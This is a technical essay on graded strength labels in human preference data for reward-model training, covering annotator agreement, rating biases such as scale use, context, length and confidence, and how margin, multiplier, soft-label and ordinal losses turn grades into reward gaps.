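If the software numbers the six grades 1 to 6, which puts −1 and 1 a single step apart, the result is 0.77. Either way, annotators who didn't agree at all about strength would still get most of the way to 0.878. The 0.89 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference could be high for the same reason. To learn whether annotators agree on strength, a developer would have to calculate agreement separately among those who preferred the same response.

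The same project also had annotators rate the helpfulness of each response alone on a five-point scale, and these ratings are more encouraging. The strength labels correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two ratings. The ratings differed by one point for 58% of the slight preferences and by three or four points for 93% of the strong ones, as we would expect from an ordered scale. But the annotators rated the two responses just before they compared them, so someone who had just given a 5 and a 1 could hardly call the difference slight. The correlation shows that people use the two scales coherently within one task, but it can't show that either scale has equal steps.

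Even when annotators had separately given two responses the same helpfulness rating, they still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time when comparing the two.

### Where annotators disagree

People can agree fairly well when they have only three options (either response wins, or they tie). In *TaP* (2025), human annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 prompts and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time.

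People agree less often on harder material. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators who compared AI-generated research ideas gave the same answer only 44% of the time (confidence interval 30% to 58%). But in 90% of the comparisons they did not prefer opposite sides, a figure that also counts cases where one person saw a tie and another saw a winner.

These annotators mostly disagreed about strength, that is, whether a difference was large enough to report. They would disagree this way even if they all had the same impression of every pair, as long as some required a larger difference than others before declaring a winner. When annotators can't choose a tie, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, they have to report a weak preference for one response in such cases, and some of those preferences will conflict.

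*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is one of the few papers to examine both kinds of consistency in the same people. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, so they judged the size of the difference but not which response was better. When they later rated some of the pairs again in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the original.

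Agreement between annotators was much lower. Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators seem to have followed fairly steady rules that others did not share, at least for meaning. Form is easier to inspect, since anyone can see that one response is a list and the other is a paragraph.

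Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Someone who answered at random, choosing each option equally often, would meet it 52% of the time. The annotators clearly did better than that, but one point is the whole difference between adjacent grades, such as "about the same" and "slightly better" on a strength scale.

AI judges agree with each other more often than people do. Two AI judges gave the same answer 82% of the time in *Distill, Debate, Discover* and more than 90% of the time in *TaP*. High agreement between AI judges doesn't mean that they share users' preferences. The memory study found that an AI judge picked the response people strongly preferred only 59.6% of the time.

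### The same person three days later

The memory study also directly tests whether a strength label predicts how stable a choice is. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one response drew on personal information the participant had supplied. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

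| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People were more likely to stand by a strong preference than a slight one. This is what one would expect if the labels carry ordinal information, and it gives developers some reason to trust "much better" labels more. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model because the slight ones were so inconsistent.

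However, this evidence is weak. With these sample sizes, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.17). That calculation also treats the 75 judgments as independent, although they came from only ten people. One or two participants who were both decisive and consistent could have produced much of the gap.

The table also counts any answer other than the original side as a change, including "about the same". That answer is one grade away from "slightly better" and two from "much better", so slight preferences would count as changed more often even if everyone's answers varied by the same amount. The labels are still ordered, but some of the instability may be hesitation near a tie rather than a reversal of preference.

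Even when people called one response much better than the other, about a quarter of the time they no longer preferred it three days later. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people who were not in its training data, which is close to the rate at which returning participants repeated their own.

A developer could try to estimate the spacing between grades from repeat rates. Suppose a person chooses independently each time, picks the better response with the same probability p, and never declares a tie. The chance of picking the same response twice is then p² + (1 − p)². The 73.9% repeat rate for "much better" implies that p is about 85%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.70 under the Bradley-Terry model. The 58.6% rate for "slightly better" implies that p is about 71% and the gap is 0.88. "Much better" would then be worth about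 1.9 times as much as "slightly better", close to the ratio when the grades are coded as 2 and 1.

That ratio is very imprecise because it rests on only 29 slight preferences. A 95% confidence interval for their repeat rate runs from about 41% to 74%. At 50%, "slightly better" would correspond to no gap, and at 74% it would correspond to the same gap as "much better". Several hundred repeated judgments would narrow the range, but the gaps would still reflect how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much an improvement matters to them.

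## Biases that annotators bring to strength labels

Averaging over several annotators reduces the random error in a strength label, but it doesn't remove errors that consistently go in the same direction. Annotators can misjudge the size of a difference in this way and still pick the better response every time, so a developer who only checks whether they agree on the winner won't notice the bias.

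### Different uses of the same grades

Some annotators save "much better" for rare cases, while others use it for any clear difference. Most of the evidence comes from ratings of single items. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), annotators differed in their average ratings of generated images, partly because they had rated different images. The differences shrank when the researchers corrected for each image's average rating. A few annotators still stood out, although the researchers judged that the bias in their data was not severe. People also differed in how they used numbers in the magnitude estimates of sentences that Langsford and colleagues collected.

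Whether people read or hear the responses also affects how they use a scale. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), one group read responses and another listened to them. When people declared a winner, their ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 41.7 points out of 100 for text and 27.9 for audio. A developer who measured strength by subtracting ratings would find preferences about 50% stronger for text. Reading may actually produce stronger preferences, but the ratings alone can't show this.

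An invented example shows how differences in scale use affect a learned reward. Dana and Eli always agree on which response is better and perceive the same gap in quality. Each labels six pairs on different prompts, two with a small gap, two with a medium gap and two with a large one. Dana uses all three grades (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"), but Eli uses only 2 and 3.

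| Gap | Dana's label | Eli's label | Eli's label, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (two pairs) | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Medium (two pairs) | 2 | 3 | 2.58 |
| Large (two pairs) | 3 | 3 | 2.58 |
| Total for six pairs | 12 | 16 | 12 |

If each comparison influences training in proportion to its label, Eli's comparisons have a third more influence than Dana's (16 against 12), and Eli's small gaps count twice as much as Dana's. If Dana labeled medical prompts and Eli labeled poetry, training will favor improvements in poetry over equally large improvements in medical responses.

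Standardizing the labels corrects the totals. The developer subtracts Eli's average (2.67) from each of Eli's labels, divides by Eli's spread (0.47), then multiplies by Dana's spread (0.82) and adds Dana's average (2). A strength of zero means no difference, so without the last two steps, Eli's 2s would become −1.41 and count as preferences for the response Eli judged worse. Standardizing can't recover the distinction between medium and large gaps, which Eli never recorded.

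Now suppose that Eli uses the grades the same way Dana does, but the developer gave Eli prompts with larger gaps, two medium and four large. Eli's labels are again 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, but this time they are correct, and standardizing makes them wrong. The labels for Eli's medium gaps become 0.85, lower than those for Dana's small gaps, and Eli's total falls from the correct 16 to 12.

Because the labels are identical in both cases, the developer can't tell from them whether to standardize. Assigning prompts at random would help, since all annotators would see about the same mix of gaps. But developers often want specialists to judge specialist answers. In the MultiPref dataset, for example, two of the four annotations on each pair came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The two vendors for HelpSteer3 also handled different kinds of prompts, so standardizing each vendor's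 labels could remove a real difference between the two sets.

### The range of recent comparisons

Annotators may also judge each gap against the others they have seen lately. The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory describes this as a compromise. One part of a rating depends on where an item falls between the smallest and largest items, and the other part depends on how many items it exceeds. For a gap of size g, the rating is

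w × (g − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap) + (1 − w) × (share of the other gaps that are smaller)

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.5 and an annotator rates a gap of 3 in two sessions. If the other gaps in the first session are 0, 1, 2 and 10, the rating is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.53. If the other gaps in the second are 0, 8, 9 and 10, it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.28. An annotator who divides the 0 to 1 scale into three equal grades will therefore label the same gap "better" in the first session and "slightly better" in the second, even though the smallest and largest gaps were the same in both.

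Context affects people's judgments even when they choose their own numbers. In 1980 Zwislocki and Goodman proposed "absolute" magnitude estimation, in which the experimenter provides no reference number and asks people to judge each item independently. They believed people have a fixed link between numbers and sensations and would use it if nothing interfered. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tested this with 40 students who judged the areas of triangles. One group saw five small triangles (1.5 to 24 square centimeters) before five large ones (48 to 768), and another group saw the large ones first. Over all ten triangles, the group that started with the small ones gave numbers about 3.4 times as large as the other group's. Two more groups, who saw larger projections of the triangles, differed by the same factor.

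Foley and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 more students, using instructions closer to Zwislocki and Goodman's. The group that saw the small triangles first still gave numbers about 2.6 times as large as the other group's. Foley and colleagues suggest that people start near the middle of the numbers they have in mind, to leave room in both directions, and then try to be consistent with their first answers.

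Ratings on a fixed scale can also depend on how early a worker sees an item. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The items' average scores were closer together when workers saw them early than when they saw them late. The researchers suggest that people rate cautiously at first because more extreme items may follow. If annotators rate the gap between two responses the same way, they will label the first few large gaps too weakly.

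None of these experiments used pairs of model responses, so it's uncertain how much context affects strength labels. Context could do the most harm when annotators work through one subject at a time. If the gaps between responses are large in a batch of coding prompts and small in a batch of poetry prompts, annotators may start using "much better" to mean a large gap for the subject at hand. They would then have standardized the subjects themselves, much as the developer did with Eli's labels, and the developer couldn't reverse this without knowing how far each person adjusted. Mixing the subjects would at least have annotators judge them all in the same context.

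### Drift and the previous comparison

The items an annotator has just seen can also affect a label. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator who was scoring texts for subjectivity a second time noticed that they tended to give a text a lower score after several highly subjective ones in a row. By analogy, a moderate gap between responses may get the label "slightly better" after several huge gaps. The observation is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

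An annotator's standards can also change between days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators marked the examples they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch.

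The researchers also checked for drift by repeating 80 items without telling the annotators. The annotator whose rate rose gave the same label to 67 of the 80, switched to "annoying" twice and never switched away from it. Hidden repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but 80 of them can easily miss a modest drift. A rise of 4.4 percentage points would have added only three or four "annoying" labels, even if every repeated item had appeared once in the first batch and once in the second.

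When prompts arrive in random order, drift affects all subjects about equally, so comparisons between subjects are still fairly reliable. If annotators label medical prompts one week and poetry the next, a drift toward stronger labels will make poetry seem more important.

Drift that annotators share is harder to remove. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working under stressful or distressing conditions changes what annotators prefer. If a whole team shifts the same way, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted preference. The paper presents a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less from comparing responses.

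### Length, order and wording

Annotators may respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as length or formatting. Participants in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of bias, because longer responses may also contain more of what the user needs. It also shows only which response people chose, not how much better they thought it was. Participants in *Same Words, Different Judgments* gave numerical ratings, which are closer to a measure of strength. They rated longer responses higher in both text and audio, and the effect was about 40% larger for text. The extra length may have been useful here too.

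Wording can change a rating a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some annotators rated prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a boron control system while ignoring alarms, and 0 to an equivalent prompt about manipulating boron levels and suppressing shutdown mechanisms. The researchers considered such cases hard to explain as noise, because 30 points was about twice the typical spread of differences within a pair.

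Features like these can change the strength label without changing which response the annotator chooses. Suppose that in a dataset of 100 pairs, the longer response is better by 2 points in half the pairs, and the shorter response is better by 2 points in the other half. Annotators always choose the better response, but the longer one seems a point better than it is, so they label the longer winners 3 and the shorter winners 1. The choices alone show no preference for length, because longer responses win exactly half the time. The strength labels introduce a bias, because they imply that being longer makes a response a point better on average.

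A developer could look for this bias by taking winners that experts judged to be better than the losing response by about the same amount, then comparing the labels given to the longer and shorter ones. Checking agreement between annotators would not be enough. In *JudgmentBench*, a comparison of methods for grading legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution that raters can agree because they all respond to surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

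Order seems to work differently, at least in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators favored the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Most of the difference comes from "slightly better" labels (18.5% against 14.8%). The two stronger grades together were split nearly evenly, at 23.1% against 21.7%. We would expect this pattern if order mainly decides close calls. Wang and colleagues also mention another explanation, that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If order is the cause, strength labels let a developer give less weight to the "slightly better" comparisons, which order is most likely to have decided.

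### Confidence reported as size

"Much better" is supposed to describe how large a difference is, but annotators may use it to mean that they are sure of their choice. Some projects ask about confidence directly, as Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did when they collected comparisons of summaries in 2020. This is a reasonable question, but confidence is not a measure of how much better a response is. An annotator can be certain that removing a stray comma improves a response, and quite unsure which of two treatments is right for a patient, even though the wrong one could be disastrous.

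Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that separates the two quantities:

log-odds of preferring A to B = (r(A) − r(B)) / q

Here q is the amount of noise in people's judgments on that prompt. If the treatments differ by 4 points and q is 4, the log-odds are 1 and people choose the better treatment about 73% of the time. If correcting the comma adds 1 point and q is 0.25, the log-odds are 4 and people choose the corrected response about 98% of the time. An annotator who reports the size of the difference will give the stronger label to the treatment comparison, while one who reports confidence will give it to the comma comparison.

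Choices between two responses can't separate the quality gap from the noise in annotators' judgments, because doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. If strength labels record confidence, they have the same limitation, and the learned reward will still favor improvements that are easy to notice. But such labels would be useful when a dataset has only one annotation per pair, because an annotator's reported confidence could partly replace repeated choices.

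Khorasani and colleagues examined whether strength predicts agreement in HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's label at a time and kept the cases where the others agreed on which response was better. The annotator whose label was set aside made the same choice 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

The 100% figure follows from the dataset's filter, which removed every pair whose three remaining labels were more than two points apart. If two annotators average more than 1.5, at least one of them answered 2 or 3. A third who preferred the other response would have answered −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the filter would have removed the pair. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that their test can't distinguish a larger gap from a gap that is larger relative to the noise.

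Developers themselves sometimes combine the size of a difference with confidence in it. Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle of the scale to include both responses that are about equal and cases where the annotator is unsure. Wang and colleagues dropped comparisons that averaged 0 because they took a near-zero average to mean low confidence. A pair of equally good poems and a pair of treatments that doctors can't choose between would both fall near the middle of the scale, although choosing the wrong treatment could matter far more.

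It would help to ask annotators separately how confident they are and how large the difference is. Suppose an annotator is 75% sure that treatment A is better and thinks the better treatment, whichever it is, is better by 4 points. The expected advantage of A is then 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4, or 2 points. Calculating this requires both answers.

### The gap in quality and the importance of the prompt

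An annotator who does report the size of the difference still has to decide whether to grade the gap in quality, by the standards of that kind of response, or how much the improvement matters. One limerick can be much better than another as a limerick without the difference mattering much, while one set of dosing instructions can be only slightly better written than another but much safer to follow.

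Only the second answer settles trade-offs between prompts, because those trade-offs need a common unit that reflects what the developer cares about. Suppose the developer cares about the quality gap multiplied by importance. The limerick has a quality gap of 3 and an importance of 1, for a total of 3. The dosing instructions have a quality gap of 1 and an importance of 10, for a total of 10. A developer who uses only the quality gaps will give the limerick three times as much weight as the dosing instructions, when it should get less than a third as much.

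The strength labels in HelpSteer2-Preference probably reflect mostly differences in quality, because they closely followed the differences between the annotators' own helpfulness ratings. If annotators had also given stronger labels on important prompts, the labels would probably have followed those differences less closely. This evidence is indirect, since a prompt's importance could have influenced the helpfulness ratings too.

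Annotators who are asked how important an improvement is may give stronger labels to common questions, reasonably thinking that these matter more. Training already averages over prompts, so a common question counts more simply because it appears more often, and the stronger labels would count its frequency twice. The instructions should therefore ask annotators to judge how much the improvement matters each time somebody asks the question. Asking what they would pay for the improvement is one way to do this, although people may overstate sums they won't have to pay.

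### Anchors, shared items and personal thresholds

The simplest remedy for differences in scale use is to show annotators an example of each grade. Examples from several subjects could also show that a small correction to a drug dose counts as "much better", so that the labels reflect how important a difference is. But when Wang and colleagues gave their annotators guidelines and examples, agreement before filtering was still only moderate. Example numbers can also determine how large people's answers are, as in the prestige experiment. Because recent items affect judgments, it seems sensible to show the examples again during the work.

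Having Dana and Eli label the same calibration pairs can solve the problem. If Eli gives 2 where Dana gives 1, Eli uses the grades differently. If their labels match, Eli's other prompts probably had larger gaps between responses, and the developer should not adjust those labels.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a formal version of this for ratings of hateful comments, using a Rasch model. The model gives each rater a severity, which raises or lowers all of that rater's grades, and estimates it separately from the comments' own scores. The researchers fitted a scale to human ratings, then placed nine language models on it. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning they more readily labeled comments as hateful. A single severity could correct for Eli, who starts every grade too early, but not for someone who often uses "slightly better" and "much better" and avoids the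 grade between them.

That person needs individual thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate how large a reward gap each grade requires, but use one set of thresholds for everybody. They report that their method tolerates annotators who consistently misjudge strength, but they tested this by moving labels one grade up or down at random. Such shifts tend to cancel out, whereas Eli's labels are always too strong. When they moved every label, the average score on a standard benchmark was 0.846, against 0.843 without the changes. The benchmark checks only whether the reward model prefers the right response, so it could miss errors in the size of the gaps.

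Estimating thresholds for each person takes a lot of labels. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 comparisons and 6,400 annotators. At three labels per comparison, that is about 120,000 labels, or 19 per annotator. Giving each annotator 20 shared pairs would require another 128,000 labels, which would more than double the total. Using the overlap that already exists requires no new labels, because every comparison with three annotators can serve as a small calibration item. A statistical model can also keep each person's thresholds close to the average unless that person's labels clearly indicate otherwise. Both approaches require knowing who gave each label, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include this.

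*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating thresholds by comparing strength labels only when they come from the same annotator. If Eli calls one preference slight and another clear, the reward model learns that the second gap is larger, but the method never compares Eli's labels with Dana's. This leaves many labels unused. In MultiPref, which has only two grades of strength, a third of the comparisons could not be matched with one that the same annotator had graded differently. Using the stated strengths this way improved the score on a reward-model benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

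Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that labeling sessions could be kept separate in the same way, which would also limit the effects of drift. But each restriction removes comparisons that a developer may need. If Dana labels only medical prompts and Eli labels only poetry, comparing labels only within each person can't show whether the gaps between responses are larger for medical prompts than for poetry.

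## How strength labels enter reward-model training

A developer can use strength labels without assigning numbers to the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two of Llama 3's four grades and discarded every comparison with a lower grade. This requires only that stronger labels be more trustworthy. But Meta had paid for the comparisons it discarded, and it gave equal weight to all those it kept.

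Other methods keep every comparison and include the grade in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If g is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins is σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g).

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Numbers for the grades, strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(g) | none |
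| Margin | −ln σ(g − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Multiplier | −w ln σ(g) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Meta tried these margins for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the multiplier with HelpSteer2-Preference. Afsharrad and colleagues trace soft labels to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and give these four probabilities as an example. People chose all the numbers in the last column by hand.

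### One comparison under each loss

Suppose an annotator calls A "much better" than B, and the reward model scores A 1 point higher. The slope of the loss at that gap determines how hard this comparison pushes the two rewards apart. Under the plain loss, the push is 1 − σ(1), or 0.27, because the model already gives A a 73% chance of winning. A margin of 3 raises the push to 1 − σ(1 − 3), or 0.88, and a multiplier of 3 raises it to 3 × 0.27, or 0.81. The soft label of 0.95 lowers the push to 0.95 − 0.73, or 0.22.

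The margin and the multiplier look almost interchangeable here, but they behave differently at other gaps.

| Current gap | Plain | Margin 3 | Multiplier 3 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The multiplier mostly affects pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The margin keeps widening the gap between the two rewards long after the model ranks the pair correctly. The soft label widens the gap until it is about 3 and narrows any larger gap.

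Wang and colleagues criticize the margin loss for staying large even when the model already prefers the right response. At a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the multiplier and 0.31 for the plain loss. They worry that such a large loss could lead training away from correct predictions. But the prediction is correct only about which response is better. If "much better" should mean a gap of 3 or more, a gap of 1 is too small, and the margin loss should be large. The objection therefore depends on whether there is reason to require a gap of 3.

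### Scales that the developer chooses

When annotators disagree, the losses produce different reward gaps from the same labels. Suppose three annotators prefer A and one prefers B. The table shows the gap in A's favor that minimizes each loss for this pair alone.

| Labels | Plain | Margin | Multiplier | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four say "slightly better" | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
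| All four say "much better" | 1.10 | 3.70 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Three say "slightly better", the dissenter says "much better" | 1.10 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.30 |

A margin increases the winning response's reward gap by roughly the size of the margin. The margins 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore space the grades equally, one unit of log-odds apart. The strong dissent in the last row has almost no effect because, under this loss, the gradient from a single comparison with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

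The multiplier makes each grade count as a number of votes. Wang and colleagues note that it amounts to sampling the stronger comparisons more often, so one "much better" label cancels three "slightly better" labels favoring the other response. Only the ratios between the multipliers matter, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the best-fitting rewards. The annotators' words are also compatible with multipliers of 10, 3 and 1, which would make one "much better" label outweigh nine "slightly better" labels.

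Soft labels set the size of the gap most directly. The loss for a single comparison is lowest where σ(g) equals p, which is at g = ln(p / (1 − p)). The four probabilities correspond to target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The strongest grade's target gap is 4.8 times the weakest's, and the step between the top two grades (1.21) is two and a half times the step between the bottom two (0.48). The engineer chose this interval scale by picking four round percentages. Soft labels do prevent saturation, because even a unanimous preference has a finite target.

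Regression uses ratings of single responses instead. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict each response's helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, by minimizing the squared error. If annotators rated two responses 4 and 1 and the model scores them 3 and 2, training raises the first score and lowers the second until the gap is 3. It would narrow a gap of 5 to 3 just as strongly. The method assumes that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 3 to 4, and that a 4 means the same on every prompt.

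In return, regression gives all prompts a common zero, which comparisons cannot. Wang and colleagues report that the regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meanings defined in the rating guidelines. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. But scores that stay within the range of the ratings don't show that the steps between ratings are equal. A developer could apply the same loss to sums of money, with a different assumption about what the numbers mean.

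### Grades defined by how many people agree

Liu and colleagues propose giving soft labels a meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. They assume only that the labels are right on average, so if 80% of people prefer A, the labels for that pair should average 0.8, even if each annotator is far off. They compare this to an English weight-judging competition, described in a 1907 article, in which guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

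This justifies the number in the loss, but the label now measures how widely people agree on a preference rather than how much better the response is. "Slightly better" would mean that people disagree about which response is better. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, so an annotator who followed the guideline would have to give that tiny improvement the strongest grade.

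Liu and colleagues prove in the same paper that any two sets of grades that are right on average have the same expected loss for every reward model. With unlimited data, labels with five grades would therefore lead to the same reward model as plain choices between responses. Finer grades help only when data are limited, because each label contains less random error. They make it possible to estimate the Bradley-Terry gap from fewer labels, but they don't correct what is wrong with it.

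The experiments fit this account. Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the probability that each response in a public dataset of plain choices would win. They then used those probabilities to draw random labels on coarser and finer scales, and trained two small reward models on the labels. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

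| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (plain choices) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with a tie) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a tie. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and nothing for the other. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, even the exact probabilities were only about half a point better than plain choices.

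A large model, then first on the RewardBench leaderboard, produced all of these labels rather than people, so the assumption that they are right on average was true by design. Plain choices were also at an artificial disadvantage, because a pair with a probability of 80% received the wrong winner one time in five, while the exact label passed on everything the large model had learned about the pair. The gains are good evidence that less noisy labels help, but they don't show whether human grades are less noisy than plain choices.

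### Thresholds learned from the data

Ordinal regression removes the need to choose numbers for the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues suppose that an annotator perceives the reward gap plus some random error, and reports whichever grade the result falls into. Three thresholds, t₁ < t₂ < t₃, mark where "slightly better", "better" and "much better" begin. The probabilities of the three grades in A's favor are then

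P(much better) = σ(g − t₃)

P(better) = σ(g − t₂) − σ(g − t₃)

P(slightly better) = σ(g − t₁) − σ(g − t₂)

where g is A's reward minus B's. Results between −t₁ and t₁ count as no preference, and mirror-image thresholds apply when B is ahead. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the gap is 1. The model then expects "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24%, no preference 20%, and some preference for B 18%. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. The thresholds can be anywhere as long as they stay in order, so the developer assumes nothing about the size of the steps.

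For the top grade, the ordinal loss is identical to the margin loss with a margin of t₃. If t₃ is 3, a pair labeled "much better" with a gap of 1 gets a push of 0.88 under either loss. The two differ on the lower grades, where the ordinal loss penalizes gaps that are too large as well as gaps that are too small. If annotators call A "slightly better" and the gap is already 3, the margin loss with a margin of 1 still pushes it wider (0.12), but the ordinal loss narrows it (−0.74).

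The ceiling solves part of the saturation problem. If every judge prefers the response with a corrected spelling and labels it "slightly better", plain Bradley-Terry training has no finite best reward gap between the two responses. With the thresholds above, the best gap is 1, halfway between 0.5 and 1.5. The best gap is still infinite only when every judge chooses "much better".

The unit of reward is not fixed, however. Multiplying the gap and all the thresholds in the example by 10 raises the probability of "slightly better" from 24% to 99%, although the responses haven't changed. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in the right interval, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. In their training runs, the thresholds and rewards kept growing. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the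 squared thresholds stabilized both.

The developer also chooses the weight of that penalty. The weight mostly determines the overall unit, which is harmless. But squaring penalizes the outermost thresholds most, so the penalty may also push the top grades closer together. The outer thresholds were already the least stable. With a light penalty, they held steady for a while, jumped, and then held steady at a new level, and Afsharrad and colleagues excluded versions of the model saved during the jumps.

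Another way to rely on order alone is to have the reward model predict ratings. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating on an ordered scale. Training raises the probability that the preferred response has the higher rating, and this probability depends only on the order of the ratings. A developer who then averages the ratings to get a single reward is again assuming equal steps between them.

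### Whether shared thresholds measure the gap

Thresholds can replace hand-picked margins, and if they are the same on every prompt, they can also provide a common scale. Strength labels can then distinguish a large gap between two responses from an easy choice between them.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on every prompt. On a spelling prompt, the true gap is 1 and annotators' errors are half the usual size. On a medical prompt, the true gap is 4 and the errors are twice the usual size. If annotators only had to pick a winner, 88% would pick the better response on each prompt, so plain Bradley-Terry training would estimate a gap of 2 for both. But 62% would call the medical improvement "much better", while only 2% would say the same about the spelling improvement. Given enough such labels, ordinal regression with these thresholds would estimate gaps of about 1.0 and 3.3, which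 are close to the true gaps even though the method wrongly assumes that errors are the same size on both prompts.

This is the best case for strength labels in training, but it depends on annotators using the same thresholds for every prompt. Annotators who have adjusted to large gaps among medical prompts might use thresholds of 2, 6 and 12 for those prompts. The medical gap, the errors and the thresholds would then all be four times their size on the spelling prompt. The two sets of labels would be indistinguishable, so any method would give both improvements the same reward gap. Khorasani and colleagues make the general point that thresholds that can vary from prompt to prompt can mask differences in noise.

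Annotation guidelines can also move the thresholds. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines called for "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't, so a wrong film release date and a wrong drug dose get the same grade. In the guidelines' example of "much better", one of the losing response's faults was labeling a list with capital letters when the prompt had asked for lower case. An annotator who followed these instructions would not be reporting how much an improvement matters, and no loss function could recover that from the labels. The top grade also has no upper limit, so an improvement of 4 and one of 100 get the same label.

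Estimating the noise on each prompt separately would help, but the data rarely make this possible. Khorasani and colleagues study a loss that subtracts a margin from the difference in reward between two responses, then divides the result by q, the noise on that prompt. They show that q can be recovered from known margins only if the margins are inconsistent with each other, meaning that the margin for A over C isn't the sum of the margins for A over B and B over C. Suppose these two smaller margins are each 1 and the margin for A over C is 3. Adding the loss's results for A over B and B over C, then subtracting the result for A over C, cancels the rewards and leaves 1/q. If the margin for A over C were 2, the same calculation would give 0 for any q.

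Khorasani and colleagues checked their training data and found that only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 met the condition, and none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2 did (excluding two records that compare a response with itself). Almost every prompt has only one pair of responses. Even for the 12, the calculation requires the exact results of the division, which the labels don't include.

If strength labels form an interval scale, the gap from response A to response C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The HelpSteer3 training data has too few suitable comparisons to test this. The test requires comparisons that form a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C, and A with C, and only one prompt has them.

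### Gains in ranking accuracy

Benchmarks such as RewardBench check only which of two responses gets the higher reward. A developer could multiply every reward on poetry prompts by ten without changing the reward model's benchmark score, but a language model trained on those rewards would do worse on other prompts in order to do better on poetry.

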